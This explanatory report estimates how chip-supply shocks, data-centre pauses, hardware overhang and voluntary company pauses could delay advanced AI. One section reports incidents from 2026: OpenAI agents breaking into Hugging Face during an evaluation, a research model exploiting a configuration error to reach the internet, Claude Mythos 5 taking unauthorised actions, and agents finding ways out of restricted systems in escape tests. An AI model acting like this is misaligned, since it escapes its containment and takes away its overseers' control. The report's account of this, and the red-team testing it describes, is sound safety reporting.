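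### How much other factories could replace

Arizona would help most at first. TSMC's first factory there uses the same family of processes as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and TSMC originally planned for it to make 240,000 wafers a year. The four leading AI designers used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025. Roughly 1.3 million CoWoS wafers are planned for 2026, about twice as many CoWoS wafers as in 2025. If the designers' need for processor wafers also doubled, Arizona could supply about 30% of it, but only if the factory made no wafers for Apple, AMD's server processors or other customers.

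Factories outside TSMC make about 10% of the world's advanced wafers, or roughly 330,000 a year. Together with TSMC's Arizona production, they could in principle meet about 70% of the AI designers' needs. The designers would have to redesign their chips and take capacity from phone makers, but AI companies have shown that they can outbid other buyers, and governments would probably want some of the capacity for their armed forces.

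Packaging is a bigger obstacle. TSMC's Arizona plan includes ten chip factories and two advanced packaging plants, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The packaging plants are not finished, and AI processors made in Arizona have so far gone to Taiwan for packaging. Intel, Samsung and the American company Amkor have similar packaging methods, but on a smaller scale than TSMC. In the first year after a loss of Taiwan, AI companies might therefore have processors and memory but too few places to join them together.

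TSMC's Arizona plants should be more useful by 2030. TSMC aims to start making 3-nanometre chips there in the third quarter of 2027 and 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, use a 3-nanometre process. TSMC has said that Arizona should eventually hold about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips, but it intends to keep its newest processes in Taiwan. Its finance chief said in The Business Times' *TSMC eyes smaller tech gap between US and Taiwan chipmaking fabs* that moving a process abroad takes at least a year.

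South Korea already makes most of the world's HBM, and Samsung is the main alternative to TSMC for processors. Korean factories received 31% of ASML's equipment sales by value in the third quarter of 2026, almost as much as Taiwan's 32%, though much of that equipment will make memory. American factories received 13%. The rest of Asia, including Japan, received 1%, so Japan is unlikely to replace much of Taiwan's output before 2030. Its state-backed start-up Rapidus hopes to begin mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in 2027, but has never made chips in volume. Vision of Humanity expects the United States, the EU, South Korea and Japan to be well placed to recover, provided they can find enough skilled workers and build complete supply chains. Building those supply chains would be hard, because factories in all these places now use materials and parts from Taiwan.

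### How long the delay might be

Forecasters who have considered the loss of TSMC have suggested that it would delay advanced AI by a few years, but these are informal judgements. A simple calculation gives a similar answer for compute. If Taiwan's output disappeared, factories elsewhere might supply a tenth as much AI compute in the first year as the world produced in the year before the loss, a third as much in the second and the same amount in the third. At recent growth rates, chips from the year before the loss would make up about 60% of the stock, so the stock would grow by 6%, 20% and 60% of its original size, reaching nearly 1.9 times that size after three years.

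Normally the stock grows that much in eight months, so compute would be about 28 months behind. If 8% of chips failed permanently each year, that would add about two months. If growth had been about to slow to 1.8x a year anyway, the delay would be just under two years.

The result depends most on how quickly supply recovers. If packaging plants opened quickly and governments gave AI chips priority, AI developers could be back to last year's supply within two years. If the war spread to Korea, developers would also lose most of their HBM, and three years would look optimistic. AI progress could fall behind by more or less than compute does, depending on how much having fewer experiments slowed the improvement of algorithms.

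## Data-centre restrictions, power and construction times

AI chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity to run. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so American limits on data centres could slow AI worldwide. In August 2026 Texas, the country's biggest market for new data centres, stopped approving connections for them to its main grid. Hundreds of towns and counties and a few other states have also imposed pauses.

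The industry measures data centres by the power they can draw. A gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a site with a million GPUs needs roughly that much.

### The Texas pause

At the end of 2024, large customers waiting to join the main Texas grid had asked for 63 GW. By June 2026 they had asked for 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, and about 90% of it was for data centres. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) explains that developers apply for several sites at once, often without a customer for any of them. McEntush writes for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has an interest in the boom, but figures from the grid operator, ERCOT, support his account. If ERCOT planned power lines for every request, households could have to pay for lines that nobody uses. Residents were also complaining about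 water, noise and pollution from gas plants in the run-up to an election.

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to audit the data centres seeking a connection. The same day, ERCOT paused its first group study of large customers and its approvals to switch on data centres and crypto mines of 75 megawatts or more (National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*). The order probably did not apply to projects in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's territory, or to data centres that planned to generate all their own power and never connect to the grid (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026).

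Abbott closed the second of these gaps on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. Builders need a stormwater permit to clear land and an air permit to run gas turbines, so the order blocked even projects with their own power plants. HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that some construction permits still went through at first, and that the agency then suspended them and shut down its automated filing system.

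The permit pause lasted eight weeks. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, two weeks after Abbott lost the election, and the first permit seems to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The grid pause has lasted longer. National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it, and the regulator will not discuss the audit until 17 December, four and a half months after the order.

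Some of that time would have been needed anyway. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT had already planned to check many of these projects, and that the order mainly moved the checks to the front of the process. The pause also led more developers to provide information. In June, only 28 of 377 companies had replied to a state survey about their resource use. By early December, developers of 95% of the projects in the audit had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

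In September ERCOT conditionally put 204 of the projects in its queue, totalling 66.4 GW, in its top tier and 158 more, totalling 127.9 GW, in a second tier for further study. It left 373 projects, totalling 302.2 GW, out of both tiers. Most of the capacity in the queue was therefore far from construction when the pause began.

### How much it delayed

Three days after Abbott's order, the research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). In November, the consultancy Rystad Energy forecast far smaller delays of about 1 GW nationwide if Texas imposes no further pause (*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline*, 2026).

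These estimates are less contradictory than they look. BloombergNEF estimated how much capacity the audit could delay. Rystad Energy estimated how much capacity will open at least three months late, and it gives speculative projects little or no weight. Only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad expects to be built still needs approval.

Texas may well impose another pause. Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor on 19 January, has promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes new protections, but has said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate that Texas has about 25 GW under construction and another 4.6 GW with permits. A further 90 GW is at an earlier stage and would be much easier to stop.

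Rystad Energy's estimates depend mostly on how long the new pause lasts:

| Texas policy | Capacity delayed |
|---|---|
| No new pause | about 1 GW nationwide |
| New pause until September 2027 | about 3 GW |
| The same pause, with slow approvals afterwards | about 7 GW |
| Pauses extended by another year | over 10 GW |

In the last case, the United States would have about 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. The missing 7 GW equals a little over three months of the additions Rystad Energy expects in 2029 and 2030. Compute would fall behind by less than that, because each generation of chips does more work per watt.

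The research firm SemiAnalysis was more worried just before the election, when permits were still frozen. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) called a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast, because they expect the state to add close to 30% of the country's new capacity in 2028.

### Towns, counties and other states

More than 300 local governments have adopted moratoria on data centres, mostly temporary freezes on new applications, but these have delayed few projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that in September SemiAnalysis checked the moratoria against its project records. About 20 GW of planned capacity was in places with a local moratorium, but only 1.5 GW of it faced a delay. A pause by New York state delayed another 0.8 GW, bringing the total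 to three projects and 2.3 GW. The count excludes the Texas permit pause.

A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the project's site and is still in force when the developer needs an approval. It doesn't revoke permits that the developer already holds. Sometimes late equipment or a lawsuit would have delayed the project for just as long anyway. Michigan has 45 moratoria that affect almost no planned capacity. But a Pennsylvania township adopted a moratorium before the developer NorthPoint had applied for a necessary approval, which pushed that approval into 2027.

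Outright cancellations are also rare. Early in 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate's database listed nine, according to Axios' *Future of Energy*. The best-known case since then is in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more than 200 data-centre buildings. Amazon had paid $427 million for a former university campus there and planned to build four more data centres, but dropped the plan in October after residents objected, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), drawing on the Washington Post. Relocations are harder to count, because a developer can quietly drop one site for another. Archie Hall of The Economist guesses that moratoria affect where companies build data centres more than whether they build them.

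The September count may soon be out of date. In October Oregon extended a freeze to air and water-discharge permits until July 2027. In November voters backed limits on data centres in 44 of 45 local ballots, according to Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026). In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) counts nine states, with 41% of the planned national capacity, where the governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause.

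These promises differ a good deal. Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants a pause on all new construction. Amy Acton in Ohio wants a pause that would lift for data centres that pay their full utility costs, bring their own energy and use union labour. Republicans still control both chambers of Ohio's legislature, so she may have to act by executive order, and she hasn't said whether she would. In Texas, a majority of state senators have signed on to SB 338, which would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid costs and tax breaks from September 2027. Unlike a freeze, rules like these would let developers keep building if they spend more money to comply.

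### Why power takes so long

Power shortages were delaying data centres well before any state paused them. American grids have little spare capacity, so almost any large new customer now has to wait for an upgrade. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports Sightline Climate's estimate that 30–50% of the AI data centres planned for that year would open late or not at all, mainly because of shortages of power and electrical equipment. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to delay nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027–28 beyond its planned year, far more than it expects the pauses to delay.

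Equipment makers have reason to hesitate before building more factories. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay from October 2025, points out that factories for turbines, transformers and switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects circuits) pay off only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Their owners have lost money in earlier booms and are less sure than AI companies that this one will last. Their caution limits how fast data centres can open, even when AI companies have plenty of cash.

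### What builders do instead

Many developers now plan to generate their own power. About half of the planned capacity in Texas would rely on such power, wholly or partly. This is still slow, because a large power plant takes two to three years to build by Epoch AI's estimate, gas turbines are scarce, and the air permit alone can take longer than the two months between the Texas pauses. Fuel can also be hard to get. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline to a campus called Project Jupiter. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, which a company uses to protect itself when events beyond its control disrupt a contract.

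Yet once the chips have arrived, almost any source of power is worth paying for. Morning Energy, a newsletter from the analytics firm Enverus, estimates that leaving delivered chips without electricity for a year costs $8.4–14.7 million per megawatt, or roughly $8–15 billion for a one-gigawatt site. A developer could pay several million dollars extra per megawatt for its own plant and still save money if this avoided a year's delay. Before construction begins, a developer has less than $1 million per megawatt at stake, so it has far more reason to wait or go elsewhere.

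Developers can also build beside an existing power plant. The Texas regulator let the developer CyrusOne put a 760-megawatt campus next to a gas plant, provided the campus can cut its demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes when the grid runs short. Amazon tried something similar beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but federal regulators refused to let the plant send it more power directly, and Amazon now pays for delivery like any other customer.

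Moving to another state requires new permits and a new place in a queue, which could easily delay a project by a year or two unless the developer already has a site there. Many do, and developers hold land for an estimated 272 GW, partly as insurance. Leaving may also cost money. Under rules that Texas proposed for large customers, a project that withdrew would get back only 20% of its remaining security deposit. The new state may be expensive too. From January, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and up to $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a gigawatt. Such long commitments should deter speculators much more than Google or Amazon.

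Builders can also go abroad, but they face the same construction times there and sometimes the same opposition. Google recently had to halt work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review.

### Epoch AI's argument about lead times

Even without restrictions, large projects take longer than small ones. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead time, meaning the time between deciding to build capacity and using it, for different sizes of investment:

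| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

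Investment rises about ten-thousandfold from the top of the table to the bottom, and lead time rises by four to five years. Epoch AI bases its figure of one extra year of lead time for each tenfold increase in investment on this comparison.

The forecast of a trillion-dollar cluster starts from OpenAI's compute, then worth at least $15 billion. If that value grew 2.2x a year, it would reach $1 trillion after 5.3 years, around 2030. Lead times less than two years longer could delay this to 2035. Epoch AI argues that investors wait for the returns from one stage before paying for the next, so the extra time accumulates.

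A simple reconstruction gives nearly the same answer. At 2.2x a year, a tenfold increase takes about 2.9 years, so each year's worth of growth adds about a third of a year to the lead time. The first stage therefore takes slightly more than a year, and the fifth takes about two and a half. Over 5.3 stages the total extra wait is:

0.34 × 5.3² / 2 ≈ 4.8 years

If investors paid for each stage before the previous one opened, the waits would overlap. The delay would then be only the increase in lead time, about 1.8 years, and the cluster would arrive around 2032. The forecast therefore depends as much on investors' willingness to pay early as on how fast anyone can build.

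Epoch AI also said that each tenfold increase might add only about four months. That would reduce the delay in the reconstruction to about a year and a half, even if investors wait.

### Construction since the forecast

Epoch AI's own counterexample was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 122 days to house over 100,000 H100 chips. A project of that size normally takes up to two years. xAI skipped two of the slowest steps by putting the chips in an existing factory building and bringing in mobile gas turbines. Other companies can copy this only while suitable empty buildings and spare turbines are available.

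A campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle is equipping for OpenAI, is a better test because the builders started from bare ground. Epoch AI noted that the developer, Crusoe, aimed to reach 1,200 megawatts in 2026, two years after construction began. By September 2026 Oracle had received six of the eight buildings, totalling about 618 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November. If they are as big as the others, the campus has about 820 megawatts. That is below the target, though the target may include power for cooling. Either way, the two-year timeline was about right. Meta's larger Hyperion campus has an expected lead time of four to five years, longer than the table suggests for its size.

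The industry as a whole hasn't slowed down yet. SemiAnalysis expected US data centres to add 38 GW in 2027, more than twice the 2026 figure, and said in September that its forecast had barely changed in a year. However, Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?* cites figures from the property firm CBRE showing that capacity under construction fell from 6.35 GW at the end of 2024 to 5.99 GW a year later. CBRE's count must be much narrower, since SemiAnalysis counted 22 GW of buildings under construction for 2027 alone.

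Investors also seem less willing to wait for returns before building more than Epoch AI assumed. Builders started work on most of the capacity due in 2027 before they could have seen returns from the capacity that opened in 2026. This suggests the shorter delay, but it is too early to be confident. In the reconstruction, the first year's worth of growth arrives only two months late, which is too short a delay to distinguish from ordinary construction delays.

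### Compute keeps growing, then goes missing

Long lead times would protect AI companies from a pause on new permits at first. About three quarters of the 33.8 GW that SemiAnalysis expected for 2027 in the 20 leading states was already under construction in November, so a pause would not affect most of it. The pause would do more damage to the further 62.2 GW that SemiAnalysis expected in 2028, most of which builders had not started.

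Suppose that builders start twice as much capacity every year, that construction takes two years, and that a nationwide freeze stops every new start in 2027. The figures are illustrative and count only data centres started since 2025:

| Year | Starts, no freeze | Starts, with freeze | Total open, no freeze | Total open, with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 GW | 10 GW | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 20 GW | 20 GW | 0 | 0 |
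| 2027 | 40 GW | 0 | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 2028 | 80 GW | 80 GW | 30 GW | 30 GW |
| 2029 | 160 GW | 160 GW | 70 GW | 30 GW |
| 2030 | 320 GW | 320 GW | 150 GW | 110 GW |

The freeze does not affect the capacity in use for two years, so someone watching only that figure in 2028 would conclude that the freeze had failed. Growth stops in 2029, even though the freeze ended long before. To catch up by the end of 2030, builders would have to start building 120 GW in 2028 instead of 80 GW. They would need 50% more turbines, transformers and electricians, all of which were already scarce before the freeze.

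AI companies could partly offset restrictions on new data centres by replacing the chips in existing ones. If a new chip does twice as much work per watt, replacing the old chips doubles a site's compute without a new grid connection. This costs more than adding chips, because the owner has to retire equipment that still works, but it would appeal to a company that has new chips and no other site with power for them.

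Developers can also choose to propose fewer projects. Additions to the US pipeline were 19% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in Solar Builder's *U.S. data center development slows in Q1*. Many of the missing projects would never have opened, so the drop may mean very little. If it does reduce AI companies' capacity, they won't notice until about 2028. The delay is longer for chip factories. If TSMC cancelled a new factory in 2027, the loss of its chips would not affect AI companies until 2031 or 2032.

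## Company pauses and the hardware overhang argument

Restrictions on data centres reduce the compute that AI companies can get, whereas a pause in training would let them keep all their compute but not train with it. Chips would keep improving and accumulating during the pause, so when it ended, companies could put several years' worth of better hardware into training at once. Forecasters call this backlog a hardware overhang.

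People who make the overhang argument conclude that a pause would delay advanced AI by less than the length of the pause, and that the rapid progress afterwards could be more dangerous than steady progress. No government has yet paused training across the industry, but OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training in 2026, for a few weeks at a time.

### How an overhang would build up

The argument runs as follows:

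1. Governments ban training runs larger than today's.
2. Chip designers keep improving their chips, and AI companies keep buying them to run the models they already have.
3. The ban ends suddenly.
4. Companies use the accumulated chips for training, and capability jumps towards its old trend.

People disagree most about the size of the jump. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. After a ban, companies might catch up completely to the level they would have reached without it, or they might continue at the old rate from where they stopped. Its author expects an outcome somewhere in between.

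Suppose the compute used in the largest training run normally grows 5x a year, and a worldwide ban stops this growth during 2027 and 2028. Suppose also that a full catch-up, if it happens, takes a year.

| Start of year | No ban | Full catch-up | Old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2028 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2029 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 2030 | 125 | 125 | 5 |
| 2031 | 625 | 625 | 25 |

If training compute grows at the old rate after the pause, every later milestone arrives two years late. If it fully catches up, the delay disappears by 2030, but compute grows 125-fold in a single year. It then rises from 25 to 125 in four months instead of twelve, so safety researchers have a third of the time to study models in that range.

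Cheaper chips alone would not produce a full catch-up. If compute per dollar kept growing at its recent rate of 1.49x a year, a fixed budget would buy about 2.2 times as much compute after two years, which would shorten the delay from 24 months to 18. If companies had also kept buying chips for their customers, and their stock had grown 2.5x a year, it would be 6.25 times as large after two years. Using the same share of it for training would shorten the delay to about ten months. To catch up completely by 2030, companies would have to increase their training budgets nearly 40-fold in one year.

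Better algorithms could add to the overhang. If researchers kept improving them 3x a year throughout the ban, and effective compute would have grown 15x a year without it, better algorithms and cheaper chips would leave a delay of about 11 months, even with a flat budget. That assumes researchers could keep making discoveries without larger training runs, which is doubtful if many discoveries help only at large scale.

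### Altman's use of the argument

In 2023 OpenAI CEO Sam Altman cited the risk of an overhang as a reason to develop AI quickly. He argued that if companies built powerful AI while compute was still scarce, the most capable systems would use much of the available hardware, and progress would be gradual enough for people to adapt.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls this argument an excuse and points out that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His conduct is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of abundant chips, though it doesn't refute the argument. Someone with that fear could have tried to slow hardware growth instead of speeding up AI.

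A better objection in the same critique is that an overhang can appear without any pause. Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. When training ends, the company can use those chips to run many copies, and the copies may find better algorithms. Continuing without a pause therefore wouldn't guarantee gradual progress either.

### Looking for overhangs elsewhere

If overhangs were common, other technologies should have had them. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found one case that came close to the pattern he was looking for, in which something outside interrupts a steady trend and progress then grows rapidly back to it.

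Progress on the land speed record stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and the first record-breaking car with a jet engine began two years of very fast progress. The record almost caught up with its old trend before progress stalled again.

Optical cables and particle accelerators also progressed slowly and then quickly, but technical difficulties had caused the slow periods. Heninger also considered American Prohibition, which banned alcohol for 13 years while industrial methods improved. He couldn't find good price data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, so a sudden fall in the cost of alcohol seems unlikely. In nuclear power, critics of regulation hope that looser rules would cut construction costs about tenfold, back to their 1960s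 level. Nobody expects costs to fall roughly a millionfold, which is what a return to the old trend would require.

This is better evidence about how bans end than about what happens when they end suddenly. Governments rarely ban a technology for a few years and then lift the ban completely. They tend to extend it or replace it with other rules, as American biologists did in 1975 when they adopted strict guidelines in place of a temporary ban on some genetic experiments. So there are few clean tests of an overhang, and a search that finds only one overhang can't rule out a second in AI.

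Supporters of the argument can also reply that AI is different because compute keeps getting cheaper and companies can turn almost any amount of it into a more capable model. The jet-powered cars fit this reply quite well, since a much larger industry had paid for their engines. Similarly, after the 1980s, other customers paid for the chips that AI later used.

AI companies now pay for much of chip development. If Nvidia and TSMC expected years of restrictions, they would invest less, and some of the chips in the overhang would never be made. Investors and students might also lose interest in AI, and talent would take longer to return than funding. How far demand for chips fell would depend on the ban's scope. If it covered only the largest training runs, companies would still want chips to serve customers and run small experiments. Such a ban would discourage chipmakers much less than a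 broad one, so it would delay AI less and leave a larger overhang.

Companies also learn from each increase in scale. AI Impacts expects a training run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the company did one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, staff and data that help pay for and build the next ones. A company that had skipped two generations would lack all of these, and buying more chips wouldn't immediately replace them.

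Even if training compute fully catches up after the ban, it reaches some levels later than it would have. In the example, it reaches 5 about 16 months late and 25 about eight months late. If dangerous systems would otherwise have appeared in the first half of 2028, the ban would have delayed them by more than a year. Whether that delay is worth a rush in 2029 depends on how much more useful research becomes once very powerful models exist. AI Impacts thinks time is most valuable then. But a catch-up shortens that period only if progress would otherwise have been slower. If AI systems were already doing most of the research, models might have passed through the same levels in a few months even without a ban.

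### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

After pretraining, AI companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. A company can stop either stage while its researchers, its other models and its products carry on. The 2026 pauses differed mainly in which stage they affected:

| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
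| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, winter | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The company had also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

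Anthropic disclosed a summer pause of its own soon afterwards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that it lasted several weeks and followed two incidents, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Pretraining researchers also worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. Reassigning staff probably disrupted Anthropic's work more than the pause in training did, because it also took people away from research and products.

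OpenAI's September pause covered the most activities but was the shortest. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems, and the agents found several ways out, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that frontier training now runs without internet access.

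OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Someone relying on the company's public statements could have thought the pause lasted 33 days, three times its real length.

Anthropic's winter delay is still under way. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Small-scale research and development continues. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are following. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*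 (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic will wait longer if he isn't satisfied with the safeguards in January, so the length of the delay isn't yet known.

In other cases, companies delayed a release but not the training. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the government made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. The companies had already built these models and could learn from them while customers waited.

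### Whether the pauses delayed anything

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the only published estimate of how Anthropic's winter delay affects AI progress. In the median run of its simulation, starting pretraining six weeks late delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. His group, the AI Futures Project, maintains the simulation, which is also the basis for the estimate of what a tenfold compute cut would do.

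In the simulation, the company catches up almost completely, whereas continuing at the old rate after the pause would have left a delay of 42 days. This makes sense if most of what improves AI continues while the company waits. Researchers still run experiments, so the January run can use better algorithms than a November run could have. The chips reserved for pretraining presumably do other work in the meantime.

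Amodei expects a larger effect. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wrote that continuing research would make up for some of the delay but by no means all. Both views could be right, because Anthropic's next model could arrive several weeks late without much changing when AI becomes dangerous, especially if existing models do more and more of the research.

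Releases so far show no obvious delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. Anthropic had presumably pretrained all three before the winter delay, so any effect of that delay should appear only in 2027. Opus 5.5 came out two days into OpenAI's September pause. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the pause had "a real competitive cost", but a rival's launch that week mostly reflects work done months earlier.

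Benchmarks are too imprecise to detect a delay of 11 days or even six weeks. If time horizons double every three months, a model that arrives six weeks late has a time horizon about 27% below the trend for that date, and one that arrives 11 days late is about 8% below. METR's estimates for individual models are often uncertain by a factor of two or more, which is much larger than either difference.

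Outsiders also have to trust the companies about what they paused. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic could see the original November date. But the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the October filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement would have carried legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but the filing doesn't show that it hurt Anthropic much.

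Even precise measurements of these pauses would be a poor guide to a pause of several years. Chips get only about 1% cheaper in 11 days and 5% cheaper in six weeks, so there was hardly any time for an overhang to build up, and none for opposite effects such as chipmakers cutting investment or researchers leaving the field. Both companies kept their staff and chips, and their investors could expect them to resume. The pauses do show that a leading company can stop some training on its own without immediately losing its position, but not how long it could stop before losing it.

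### Calls to slow down together

Competition is one reason Anthropic and OpenAI want others to slow down too. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It thought one lab pausing alone would mainly change who was ahead. It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

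In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to coordinate later, not an immediate slowdown.

By autumn the companies were asking for more, but not for a halt. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

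Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait achieves more than the six-week delay to pretraining because it applies again to every new model. But Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

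### What an international limit could cap

Proposals to slow AI differ in what they limit, and most would leave companies able to advance in some other way:

| Limit on | Accumulated hardware | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a training run | Keeps growing | Makes each permitted run more effective |
| A company's R&D compute | Keeps growing, but mostly for serving customers | Slows, because companies run fewer experiments |
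| The production of AI chips | Grows more slowly or not at all | Continues on existing chips |
| The capability of a model | Keeps growing | Continues, but can't take a model past the limit |

A fixed ceiling on training compute would become less effective as algorithms improved. Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. If algorithms improved 3x a year, a permitted run could match Grok 4's effective compute in under six years. At 10x a year, it would take less than three. The ceiling would stay effective for longer if most improvements worked only at large scale.

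To address this, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of AI training. People could keep using current, safe AI applications. The countries would have to verify each other's compliance, because they don't trust one another. This would be difficult because, as Anthropic wrote in June, "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Research may be even harder to monitor, because a few people can develop a new idea on a small number of chips.

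Lifland favours caps on R&D compute, which should slow algorithmic progress without anyone having to judge which ideas are dangerous. Governments could also tax research compute below the cap and limit individual training runs, in case companies tried to evade the cap. But companies could keep buying chips to serve customers, and those chips would be available for research if the cap ended.

Limiting chip production would prevent that build-up. A cancelled factory also takes years to replace, so companies couldn't quickly make up for the lost chips once the limit ended. But the limit would raise costs for everyone who uses AI chips, including hospitals and scientists with no part in frontier research, while leaving AI companies free to experiment on the chips they already had.

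OpenAI prefers limits on capability, and proposes that companies show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive thresholds. It suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the main yardstick. Such a rule would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from more compute. However, companies with models just below a threshold could hold large stocks of chips, ready to advance quickly once regulators accepted their safeguards. Lifland prefers compute caps, and warns that the current state of the science will make it hard to settle whether a model is safe enough.

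The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how countries can work around a narrow limit. It stopped almost all construction of new battleships, but the United States found ways to get better performance from ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left. Meanwhile, aircraft kept improving, and aircraft carriers became more important than battleships. A limit on large training runs could similarly push companies towards combining many smaller models.

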